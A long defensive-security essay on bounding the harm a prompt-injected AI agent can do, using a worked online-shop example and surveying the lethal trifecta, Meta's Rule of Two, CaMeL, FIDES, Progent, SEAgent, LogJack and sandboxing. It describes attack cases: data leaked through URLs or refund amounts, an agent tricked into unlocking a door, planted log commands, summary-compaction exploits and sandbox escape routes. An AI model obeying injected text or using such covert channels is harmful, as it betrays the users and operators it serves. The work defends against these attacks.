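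Commey tested several set-ups against 74 attacks, and 66 succeeded when a list of permitted tools was the only protection. Commey assembled the attacks to target weaknesses of this kind, so the figure doesn't show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Commey also found eight flaws in the system built to solve the problem. Seven were gaps between a name and the thing it referred to, which may be more worrying for anyone drawing up a list.

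For agents that operate a web browser, a list of tools barely begins to define the limit on harm. Christodorescu and colleagues note that these agents work through clicks and keystrokes, and that rules written at that level make little sense. A click can open a photograph or close a bank account. They describe a system, ceLLMate, that applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to websites, which show much more clearly what each action does.

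### The shop's total

The figures here are invented. Suppose a hijack lasts at most three days and the payment service limits refunds to £1,000 a day. If the service resets its count at midnight, a hijack from noon on Monday to noon on Thursday could use four daily allowances and cost £4,000. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period instead reduces the maximum to £3,000.

The shop's harm bound must be higher than £3,000, because the agent can also read all 10,000 customer records and email them to the attacker. If each exposed record costs the shop £10 in letters, advice and compensation, exposing all of them would cost £100,000. Catching the hijack sooner would save money on refunds but might not protect the records, since a program could copy them all within the first hour.

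The shop can't put a maximum on what the agent's emails could cost, because nothing limits how many it sends or what they lead people to do. One message could redirect a delivery worth £500 or £50,000, and others could ask customers for their card numbers.

Now suppose the shop replaces only the email tool. The agent can no longer write its own messages and must pick one of twelve standard replies. The mail service fills in the customer's name and order number and sends the reply to the customer who opened the ticket. The service sends at most 200 replies a day, and a wrong one costs £2 to put right.

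| Effect | Worst case before the change | Worst case after it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Customer records | £100,000 | The agent can read them but has no listed way to send them out |
| Email | No limit | 600 wrong replies, £1,200 |
| Total | No limit | £4,200 |

The agent still has the same access to the database, but the worst case for the records has changed because it has lost its obvious way of sending them to anyone. By comparison, halving the daily refund limit would have saved the shop £1,500 over three days but left no limit on the total.

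The £4,200 figure depends heavily on the words "no listed way". The agent still chooses the amount of each refund, and a refund of between 1p and £50 can take 5,000 values, so three refunds to the attacker's account could carry a customer's phone number. This is a slow way to steal 10,000 records, and the shop could make it slower by allowing only refunds that match the price of an order. But leaks like this are hard to rule out. Only two of the 74 attacks got past Commey's own system, and both hid a secret in traffic to an address that the rules allowed.

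### Harm if hijacked and expected harm

The £4,200 bound, L, is *conditional* because it applies only if a hijack happens. If at most one hijack can happen in a year, with probability *p*, the expected harm for that year is at most *p* × L, or £420 when *p* is 10 per cent.

Expected harm is the better guide when the shop can absorb the loss and is deciding which precautions are worth paying for. If having a manager check every refund costs £5,000 a year, that is far more than the shop could expect to lose.

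The conditional bound matters more when one bad year could bankrupt the business. Suppose the shop has £20,000 in reserve and can choose between two designs. One has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing £100,000, and the other has a 50 per cent chance a year of losing £3,000. The first has the lower expected annual loss, £1,000 against £1,500, but it is the only one that can bankrupt the shop. The conditional bound is also the better guide when the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk, such as the customers in the database, or when nobody has a believable estimate of *p*. A company that runs thousands of agents might reasonably plan around the average loss, but only if one attack can't hijack many of them at once.

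Even when the shop assumes a hijack, its other premises might be wrong. If it is 95 per cent sure of each of the six, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 30 per cent, and would be about 26 per cent if their failures were independent. The shop can investigate these doubts because they concern its own engineering, but an attacker will also be looking for the premise that fails. It is therefore more honest for the shop to state its limit along with the assumption most likely to break it: a hijack costs at most £4,200, unless the agent can send out customer records in a way the engineers missed, in which case it could cost another £100,000.

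## Which kinds of access should one agent not combine?

The online shop cut its worst-case loss from an unlimited sum to £4,200 without removing the agent's access to any customer records. It only stopped the agent from sending arbitrary text to arbitrary recipients. Security researchers have turned the same idea into general rules about which kinds of access are dangerous together, and some have built systems that enforce the separation in code.

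### The lethal trifecta

The best-known rule comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data away

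To steal data through a hijacked agent, an attacker needs the agent to have access to private data, untrusted content, and a channel to the outside. The untrusted content contains the attacker's instructions, and the attacker receives the data through the outside channel. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, no matter how easily the model is fooled.

The outside channel is the easiest to overlook, because an agent can leak data without an email tool. Loading an image or following a link sends a web address to somebody's server, and the address can contain stolen text. Willison lists 14 products or features in which this kind of attack worked between April 2023 and February 2025, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by closing the channel the data left through.

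One of the three was GitHub's official connector, which lets agents work with the code-hosting site. This one tool gave an agent the whole trifecta, letting it read public bug reports that anyone could file, open private code and publish proposed changes. More often, users assemble the trifecta themselves from several vendors' tools, and then no single vendor can fix the problem.

### Meta's Rule of Two

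Willison's rule covers only the theft of data. A hijacked agent could also delete files or pay a stranger without revealing anything. Meta's Agents Rule of Two covers more of these harms by allowing an agent at most two of three properties within a session:

- **[A]** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **[B]** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **[C]** it can change state or communicate externally

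"Changing state" means doing something that lasts, such as deleting a file or booking a flight. A new session begins when the agent restarts with an empty context (the text the model works from). If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent.

Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to gather the user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. Each permitted pair of properties stops this attack at a different point.

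| Pair | What Email-Bot can do | Why the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| [BC] | Read mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | The spam never reaches the model |
| [AC] | Read and send anything, but without access to sensitive data, for instance in a test environment | There is nothing worth stealing |
| [AB] | Read everything, but write only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft | The agent can't deliver the messages to the attacker |

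The [AB] version still sends email, so "removing" a property can mean narrowing it until what remains seems harmless. The shop did this when it replaced free-form email with twelve standard replies. Two developers could both claim to follow the rule and build agents with very different worst cases, depending on what they left in place.

Meta recommends using the rule alongside least privilege, because the rule doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. It is meant to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection and doesn't cover others, such as misinformation in the agent's reply. It is also hard to apply to some of the most popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

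### Changing access partway through

Meta lets an agent move from one pair to another within a session if it does so in a safe order. For example, an agent might start in [AC], browsing the web, and then make a one-way switch to [B] by disabling communication when it opens internal systems. Even if a web page has hijacked the agent by then, it can no longer send anything out.

A mathematical analysis shows what this switch depends on. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if it can leak only what the reference agent can also leak. Suppose a user lets an assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that obtains her password reset code adds a leak, but one that obtains her calendar does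 not, because the attacker could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting.

Dongol then used proof-checking software to test three places to put a lock that removes the agent's sending tool for the rest of the run.

| When the lock closes | What can leak |
|---|---|
| After the agent reads an attacker's email and then a secret | The secret |
| After the email but before the secret | Anything private already in the agent's memory |
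| Before the email | Nothing |

Meta's switch corresponds to the middle row. It is therefore safe only if communication stays off and the agent starts with nothing private in memory, such as notes from an earlier session or personal details in the user's request. Dongol proved that if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, a system permanently removes every tool an injection could call, no plan leaks more than it would have leaked anyway.

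The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the attacker can't time the agent's messages. It applies only to agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, which excludes agents like the shop's that choose each step as they go. It also covers only leaks, not injections that waste money without revealing anything. Dongol points out that a monitor that refused every call would pass the test, so engineers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

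### From sources to sinks

A rule that covers a whole agent is crude, because most of the agent's actions are harmless even when it holds all three properties. OpenAI describes a narrower approach called source–sink analysis. A *source* is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page. A *sink* is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, so engineers can leave both in place if they put a reliable check between them.

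In ChatGPT, one such check is Safe Url, which tries to detect when a web address would carry information from the conversation to someone else. The information can be innocent, as in an example from OpenAI's help pages where a link to a car search service includes the fact that the user lives in London.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the check uses an index of public web addresses, built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If a link's exact address is in the index, the agent can load it automatically, because an address that existed independently of the conversation is much less likely to contain that user's secrets. Otherwise, the system tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. A list of trusted sites wouldn't be enough, because many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses, and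 an attacker could use one to reach their own server.

OpenAI says it aims to stop the agent from quietly leaking data through the web address itself. It doesn't promise that the page is trustworthy. The agent also seems able, in principle, to leak a little information through its choice of which public page to load, much as it could through the amounts of the shop's refunds.

Another rule, which David C quotes from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the information it is processing. This directly addresses the confused deputy problem. While reading a customer's ticket, the shop's agent could do only what that customer could do, so it could open his order but not the other 9,999 customers' records.

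If the shop applied the rule strictly, though, the agent also couldn't issue refunds, because customers can't approve their own refunds. The shop would have to give that decision to something that hasn't read the ticket, such as software that checks the order against the delivery records.

### Designs that separate reading from deciding

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, set a stricter standard. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input should not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents built on today's kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so they describe six designs for more limited agents.

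| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still control |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The choice of action, if he wrote the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | The contents of a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | The answer about his own document |
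| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | The values that the reading model extracts |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading models | The data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request after turning it into, say, a database query | The query, if he wrote the request |

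Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. With plan-then-execute, an injection hidden in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or open another file. But it can still rewrite the schedule, so the boss might miss a meeting. For an agent that writes to customers, a false message could be the main harm, and this design would do little to prevent it.

### One request, step by step

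*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the fourth design in the table. In that design, the reading model might return a false value, which the planning model then uses without seeing it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which fixes this weakness.

Another of Willison's posts, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), follows a request through the system. A user asks her assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Suppose an attacker has planted an injection in that email.

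1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, asks the reading model for Bob's address and sends a reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email and tags it with its source.
3. The reading model reads the email, and the injection makes it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. It has no tools, and the program accepts only an email address from it.
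4. The interpreter stores the address and records that it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the user's policy. It sends the message if the recipient is on her trusted list, and otherwise it can ask her to approve the address.

The original Dual LLM design had no check like the one in step 5, so the reminder could have gone straight to the attacker. In CaMeL, the attacker gets it only if the user approves an address she doesn't know. Even then he receives only a meeting reminder, because the planning model wrote the text before any part of the system read his email. He might also redirect the reminder to the wrong person on her trusted list, which the policy would allow.

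However, the interpreter and the policy both have to be correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program might change a value only if a secret condition is true. When the condition is false, that line never runs and the value gets no tag, but anyone who sees the unchanged value can work out the secret. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL checks its policies only at each tool call, not before the program runs. Users also have to write and maintain these policies, and Willison, after two decades in application security, says that makes him "deeply nervous".

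### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, attaches two labels to every piece of data: whether it is trusted and who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the rules for combining them. If the agent produces *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* is untrusted if either of them is, and

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

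For example, if sales and finance may read one report, and finance and legal may read another, only finance may read a summary of both.

FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. Under its strictest policy, an action with real consequences goes ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it, and a message goes out only if all its recipients may read everything in it. Costa and colleagues point out that the check on recipients wouldn't prevent a hijack by itself, but would limit the effect, since the agent still couldn't send data to anyone who wasn't allowed to see it. This bounds the harm to confidentiality whatever the model does, provided the labels are right. The bound covers only direct transfers, so someone who can watch which tools the agent calls might still infer something confidential from the order of the calls.

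Like CaMeL, FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model. The planner can open the text, but its context then becomes untrusted and the checks block most consequential actions. Often the planner needs only a little information from the text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. The reading model can answer yes or no, and the planner can then pass the details to the calendar without seeing them. An attacker could still create a false meeting, but could hardly give the planner new instructions through a single yes or no.

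### What the separation costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated everyday tasks, using OpenAI's older GPT-4o model. The middle column gives results for an ordinary agent with the same policy checks but without FIDES's hidden values. The completion rates come from runs without attacks.

| | No defence | Policy checks only | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful injections | 152 | 0 | 0 |
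| Office tasks completed | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel tasks completed | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking tasks completed | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging tasks completed | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

A simple average of the four completion rates falls from 84 per cent without a defence to 50 per cent with FIDES. According to the paper's summary, FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner, but that comparison refers to the middle column.

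Some tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the names of hidden values. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, compared with 41 per cent with GPT-4o. Other tasks failed by design. FIDES blocks many banking tasks because they require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how an injection works.

The findings of zero successful attacks also need careful interpretation. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This tests the checks cleanly, but an operator doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. They also inspected the apparent successes by hand and discounted some, including attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions or revealing private data.

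### Where the rules break down

The Rule of Two permits some dangerous pairs. In *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), Willison at first welcomed the rule because it covers changes of state as well as data theft. He then reported a correction on Hacker News. Meta's diagram marked untrustworthy inputs combined with the ability to change state as safe, but he thought this pair could do harm even without private data. For instance, an agent that reads strangers' comments and updates a shop's public website could post a fraudulent phone number. Ariel Fogel of OWASP called both rules useful heuristics, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but said researchers had already shown attacks that need only two of the properties.

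"Untrusted" is also hard to define. The [BC] version of Email-Bot is allowed to read mail from close friends, but a friend can forward a stranger's message or lose control of his account. Even the shop's own order database contains delivery notes typed by customers. If the operator labels such text as trusted, an attack can get through even when the rest of the system works perfectly, but if he labels everything as untrusted, the agent may be unable to do much.

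The most useful assistants tend to need all three properties. Someone who asks an agent to handle her inbox wants it to read strangers' messages, look things up in her files and reply. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the two-model design can't do tasks whose steps are set out in the untrusted text. The planner would have to read that text to work out the steps, which would break the separation.

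### The defenders' reply

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, accept that systems such as CaMeL and FIDES have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent, a smaller loss than GPT-4o showed in banking and messaging. But they object to the comparison because earlier tests gave protected agents no credit for tasks that needed a person's approval, while scoring unprotected agents as though someone were there to approve everything. They argue that, in practice, unprotected agents already have to ask a person before taking consequential actions.

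When nobody could approve actions, an ordinary agent running on o3-mini could complete only 24.3 per cent of the tasks, while FIDES completed 50.1 per cent. Prudentia, a newer version that gives the planner information about the policies so that it can work within them, completed 59.1 per cent. When people could approve actions, the ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals across all the tasks, and FIDES needed 18.8. On this view, the separation saves people work because they have to review only the actions that the system can't clear using the labels.

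Prudentia also lets a user vouch for a whole piece of text. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, she can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if she misses an injection in the email, she also approves the attacker's instructions. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their tests that people would catch malicious actions, which is far from certain in practice.

In another test, on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia blocked every attack, needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. The tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to base a decision on what strangers had written.

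How much a company loses by separating its agent's access therefore depends heavily on the work. Many of the shop's tickets may be simple. For these, a reading model could extract the order number and report whether the customer wants a refund, and ordinary software could check the rest. But a customer might write that his parcel went to his old address and that a shop employee promised to send another to his sister. He is asking the agent to act on his story. The shop can have a person read that ticket, or let the agent decide and include a false story in its estimate of the worst case.

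## How far do narrow permissions and short-lived credentials reduce the harm?

Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do, and short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use them. The online shop's engineers could use both to cut the number of customer records exposed to a malicious ticket from 10,000 to one. Deciding what to allow is harder when an agent's task is given in ordinary language and changes as the agent works.

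### How a service decides whether to accept a call

When the shop's agent requests a £30 refund, the model writes the name of the refund tool and the details of the call, and ordinary software sends them to the payment service. The service doesn't receive the customer's ticket or the model's reasons. It receives a *token* with the request, a string of characters that works rather like a hotel key card. The service checks the token to establish whose rights the agent is using, which actions and resources those rights cover, and when they expire, and it rejects any request outside those limits.

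The simplest way to set up an agent is to let it use the account of the employee who started it. The agent then has all her permissions, including many it will never need. Logs also record the agent's actions under her name, so after an attack her employer might struggle to tell her actions from the attacker's. The alternative is a *scoped credential*, a token valid only for named actions, named resources and a short time.

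The shop also has to keep the token where the agent can't read it. Otherwise, an attacker can make the agent send him the token, and he can then use it from his own computer even after the shop switches the agent off. If a separate program holds the token and attaches it to each outgoing request, the attacker can use it only through the agent. That program can also check the details of each request, though only if the request passes through it. For example, it could compare each refund with the order, even if the payment service recognises only a broad permission such as "issue refunds".

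### One ticket, one order, one hour

Suppose a customer writes about a broken kettle that cost £30. The table compares two ways of setting up the agent, again with invented details.

| | Agent with a manager's rights | Agent with a token for this ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | All 10,000 | The sender's |
| Refunds | Any order | The kettle, up to £30 |
| Prices and stock | Can change them | No access |
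| Access ends | When the manager's account closes | After an hour |

Most of the improvement comes from the narrow scope. A program could copy all 10,000 records in well under an hour, so a one-hour token with the manager's rights would hardly protect them. Expiry helps mainly against an attacker who steals a token and tries to use it later, and even then only if the agent can't renew the token by itself.

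The scope also has to come from something the attacker can't write. If the program that issues tokens reads the order number from the ticket, an attacker can type in another customer's order number. The program should use the sender's login instead.

Suppose the shop receives 300 tickets a day, each from a different customer. If it starts a fresh agent for each ticket, a malicious ticket exposes only the record of the customer who sent it. If a single agent handles them all, an attacker who hijacks it can use every token that arrives afterwards, and could reach 900 records in three days. That is far fewer than 10,000, but issuing a separate token for each ticket no longer limits the harm to one customer.

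### Rules for each call

The shop can write its permissions in advance because most tickets need the same few actions, but a personal assistant gets a different kind of request every time. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the permissions for each task and ordinary software enforces them. The rules cover both the tool and the details of the call, so a rule might allow messages to one named person only. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

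In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email.

1. From the request alone, the policy-writing model allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding the tools for this.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the rule so that messages can go only to that name.
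4. One of the recent emails contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

The second and fourth steps are awkwardly similar, because in both of them an email leads the agent to seek more access. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one using an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

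*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

The set of allowed calls cannot grow without approval, even if an injection has fooled the model that writes the rules. On AgentDojo's simulated everyday tasks, only 6 per cent of rule updates needed approval.

| How Progent handled new permissions on AgentDojo | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| The first policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| The system approves every request | 1.0% |
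| A careful person reviews every request | 0% |

Shi and colleagues used automatic approval in their main tests to imitate a careless user. The 1.0 per cent figure therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules rather than any protection from the solver, since every expansion was approved automatically. The 0 per cent figure depends on the researchers' assumption that the reviewer would reject any malicious address. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent with automatic approval cut successful attacks from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

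The protected agent completed about as many tasks as the unprotected one on both benchmarks, and three kinds of attack aimed at the policy-writing model raised the attack success rate only slightly. But the team left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the user towards a different hotel. Booking a hotel is part of the task, so no limit on permissions would stop these attacks.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when writing such rules by hand, and that model-written updates depend on the model ignoring malicious text. The second objection clearly applies when the system approves every request. When a person decides instead, the harm depends on how carefully they read each request.

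### Fixed labels and hidden tools

An operator can set general rules in advance instead of writing new ones for each task. *Mandatory access control* enforces central rules that ordinary users and programs can't override. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents with a system called SEAgent. Engineers label each tool by what it can affect, how sensitive its actions are and whether its output is trustworthy. SEAgent then tracks how information moves between users, agents and tools. One rule blocks a sensitive action if untrusted outside information led to it.

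SEAgent tracks messages between agents, so it can catch a confused deputy that a list of each agent's permissions would not reveal. Ji and colleagues installed a malicious search agent alongside an agent that controlled a smart lock. The search agent had no permission to open the door, so before each search it asked the other agents to unlock the door, and the lock agent did.

SEAgent stopped every attack in the team's tests and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. However, the team measured security on two benchmarks and usefulness on two others, so the two results come from different tasks. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates tools from each other, reduced task success by up to 34 per cent in the team's tests.

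Like FIDES, SEAgent depends heavily on its labels. If the shop's engineers mark tickets as untrusted, SEAgent's rule could block every refund. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, a default that Saltzer and Schroeder warned against.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes hiding dangerous tools until the task needs them. An agent that only summarises an email never gets the tool for sending one. If the user wants a reply, the tool appears after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. The software that runs the tools must also refuse calls to hidden ones, or an attacker could guess a tool's name and get the agent to call it.

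Their main test suits an assume-compromise argument well, because the simulated agent obeyed every injection whose target tool it could see.

| Tools the agent could see | Successful injections |
|---|---|
| All of them | 100% |
| Only those needed for the next step | 25% |
| The same, with dangerous tools hidden until authorised | 0% |

Seven real models gave the same 25 and 0 per cent. This is weak evidence about the models, because Iyer and Babu designed 20 of the 80 tasks so that a dangerous tool offered a shortcut, but it shows that the result didn't depend on the model refusing.

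The system finished every legitimate task at its recommended setting. When the researchers set its penalty for risky steps too low, it failed half of the tasks that needed a dangerous tool. They also found that the protection collapsed if injected text could forge an authorisation. In the benchmark, the agent can gain approval to delete a file simply by reading it, so a real operator would have to define authorisation more strictly. Once the email tool is available, an attacker can still try to change the recipient, so the operator also needs rules like Progent's for the details of each call.

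### Taking away the power to change anything

For some jobs, an operator can remove every tool that changes something. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) studied agents that investigate cloud system faults by reading logs, which are software's records of its activity. A stranger can often get text into a log by causing an error, because many error messages include whatever the user typed.

Shah planted 32 malicious instructions in logs, error reports and similar records, and tried each one five times on eight models. The test software intercepted the commands, so none ran. The prompt allowed the agent to fix problems in one set of trials and prohibited this in another.

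| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued the planted command when told not to fix anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
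| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but in 19.4 per cent of trials it issued some other command that Shah classed as dangerous. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44 per cent of trials with harmless logs, where there was no attacker. Narrow permissions would limit the damage from these mistakes as well. Microsoft's filter detected only one of the 32 instructions and Google's detected none, although both caught the same text when Shah removed the surrounding log.

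The last column measures how well the model obeys an instruction, which a hijacked model can ignore. Shah argues that the operator should take away the tools instead, because an agent that can only read can't run an attacker's code or give the attacker more privileges, whatever the logs contain. Shah didn't test this, but it follows if the cloud service refuses every change the agent requests.

A read-only agent can still leak any secrets it reads if it has a way to send them out. It can also recommend the attacker's command to an engineer who has permission to run it. Devstral justified one planted command by writing "The resolution is documented in the logs", which a tired engineer might well accept. The operator also loses automatic repairs, and LogJack doesn't measure how many useful repairs would be lost.

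### Who writes the permissions, and what had it read?

Least privilege works only if somebody knows the agent's job. When a user gives an agent a second task, the safest course is to clear the agent's context and work out its permissions again. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the agent then loses whatever it had learned.

Keeping the first task's permissions can also prevent an agent from completing the next task. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, gave agents two tasks in a row, with no attacker involved. When Progent kept the policy it had written for the first request, the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions. When Progent wrote a new policy for each request, the agent completed it in 41.

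The risk is that an attacker's text influences the new policy. Progent handles this fairly carefully. The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything else. It later decides, without seeing the latest tool result, whether the policy might need updating. It reads that result only if it decides to propose a change.

This protection can fail in a long session. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read at once, many agents replace the earlier part with a model-written summary, a step called *compaction*. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex inserted the summary as a user message. Progent treats the latest user message as the request, so after compaction it could mistake the summary for the user's own words.

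In one example, a user asks a banking agent what he spent in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the question doesn't require one. When the conversation is compacted, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats this as a request and writes a policy that allows exactly one transfer, to the attacker. In a test of 100 combinations of task and attack, 31 attacks succeeded after compaction with Progent and 33 without Progent. The failure occurs when Progent writes a policy for each request, as it did in these tests. Progent's own software normally writes the initial policy once per session, but that arrangement left most of the second tasks unfinished.

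A better summariser solves only part of the problem. Stronger models usually marked injected instructions as suspicious but rarely marked false information. In one test, the user had already said which account should receive his rent, and an attacker's notice mentioned a different account without giving any instruction. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91 per cent of cases with one policy-writing model and 59 per cent with another, while policies based on the user's own words never allowed it.

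Leaving the attacker's account number out of the summary didn't reliably prevent the attack either. Sometimes the policy then allowed a payment but didn't specify the recipient, so the attacker's transfer could still go through.

Fei and colleagues also proved a limit on any system that sees only text and doesn't know who wrote it. Let *p*_L be the probability that the system accepts an account number from a genuine record, and *p*_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

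*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which measures how much texts containing genuine records differ from texts containing forged ones. It ranges from 0, when the two are impossible to tell apart, to 1, when they can always be told apart. If an attacker can imitate a landlord's notice perfectly, the system will accept the false account just as often as the real one.

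Their solution is to have the agent read the summary while the policy-writing model reads only the user's own messages. Software marks these messages with a cryptographic code when they arrive and then copies them unchanged. If a message is missing or altered, the new policy allows nothing. None of 40 attacks succeeded with this change. An attacker might still block the user's task by removing or altering a message. And if the user says "pay the account on the notice", the system still has to establish who wrote the notice.

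### When one agent acts for another

Authorship is harder to trace when agents pass work to each other. In *Conflux*, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) propose allowing an action only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission to take it. For example, if Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record using a report by Ben, the agent may do so only if both Ava and Ben have permission to make that update. In the smart-lock attack, the malicious search agent influenced the request to open the door, so the door would stay shut unless that agent also had permission to open it.

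The rule depends on a complete record of who influenced what, because leaving someone out could allow an action that person had no right to take. It can also block legitimate work. It would stop the shop's agent from paying any refund, as would the rule that lowers a model's privileges to those of whoever supplied its information.

Delegation offers a way around this. The shop could record a grant giving the customer the right to a refund on his own order. Under the proposed rules, a grant must be on record, still in force and within the authority of whoever issues it, so an agent can't pass on more authority than it has. But Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have specified delegation only in small formal models and haven't enabled it in their running software. Their AgentDojo runs involved only reading data, so the results don't show whether the system stops harmful actions. Buckley and Schroeder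 de Witt also don't claim that agents could still finish their work under the system.

For the kettle, the grant would be much like the token for one ticket. It would allow a refund of up to £30 on that order for a limited time. The shop would still have to decide whether to believe the kettle was broken.

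## How well do sandboxes and network restrictions contain a hijacked agent?

A token limits what an agent can ask of one service, such as a refund on one order, but it does much less to limit an agent that can run programs on somebody's computer. Suppose the shop's web developer maintains its website with a coding agent on her laptop, and the agent reads bug reports that any customer can file. If a report hijacks the agent, the attacker could run any program she could run, open her files and connect to any address her laptop can reach.

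A *sandbox* is an environment, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, that restricts which files, programs and networks a process can reach. It can considerably reduce the harm a hijacked agent does. But in 2026, agents repeatedly got past sandboxes by two routes that designers had left open. They wrote files that trusted software outside the sandbox then acted on, or they went through a service that the sandbox allowed them to contact.

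### Why a list of approved commands isn't enough

The simplest protection for a coding agent is a list of commands that it may run. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which draws on its AI Red Team's experience, explains that the agent's own software can check a command before it starts but can't monitor or control what the program does afterwards. An attacker can therefore use an approved tool to launch a forbidden one. Restrictions set in the operating system apply to all of these programs, however they started, because the operating system runs beneath them.

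NVIDIA treats restrictions on network connections, writing files outside the project, and changing configuration files as mandatory. It only recommends most of the others. It bases this ranking on its red team's experience with prompt injection, not on a measured comparison.

### The layers of a sandbox

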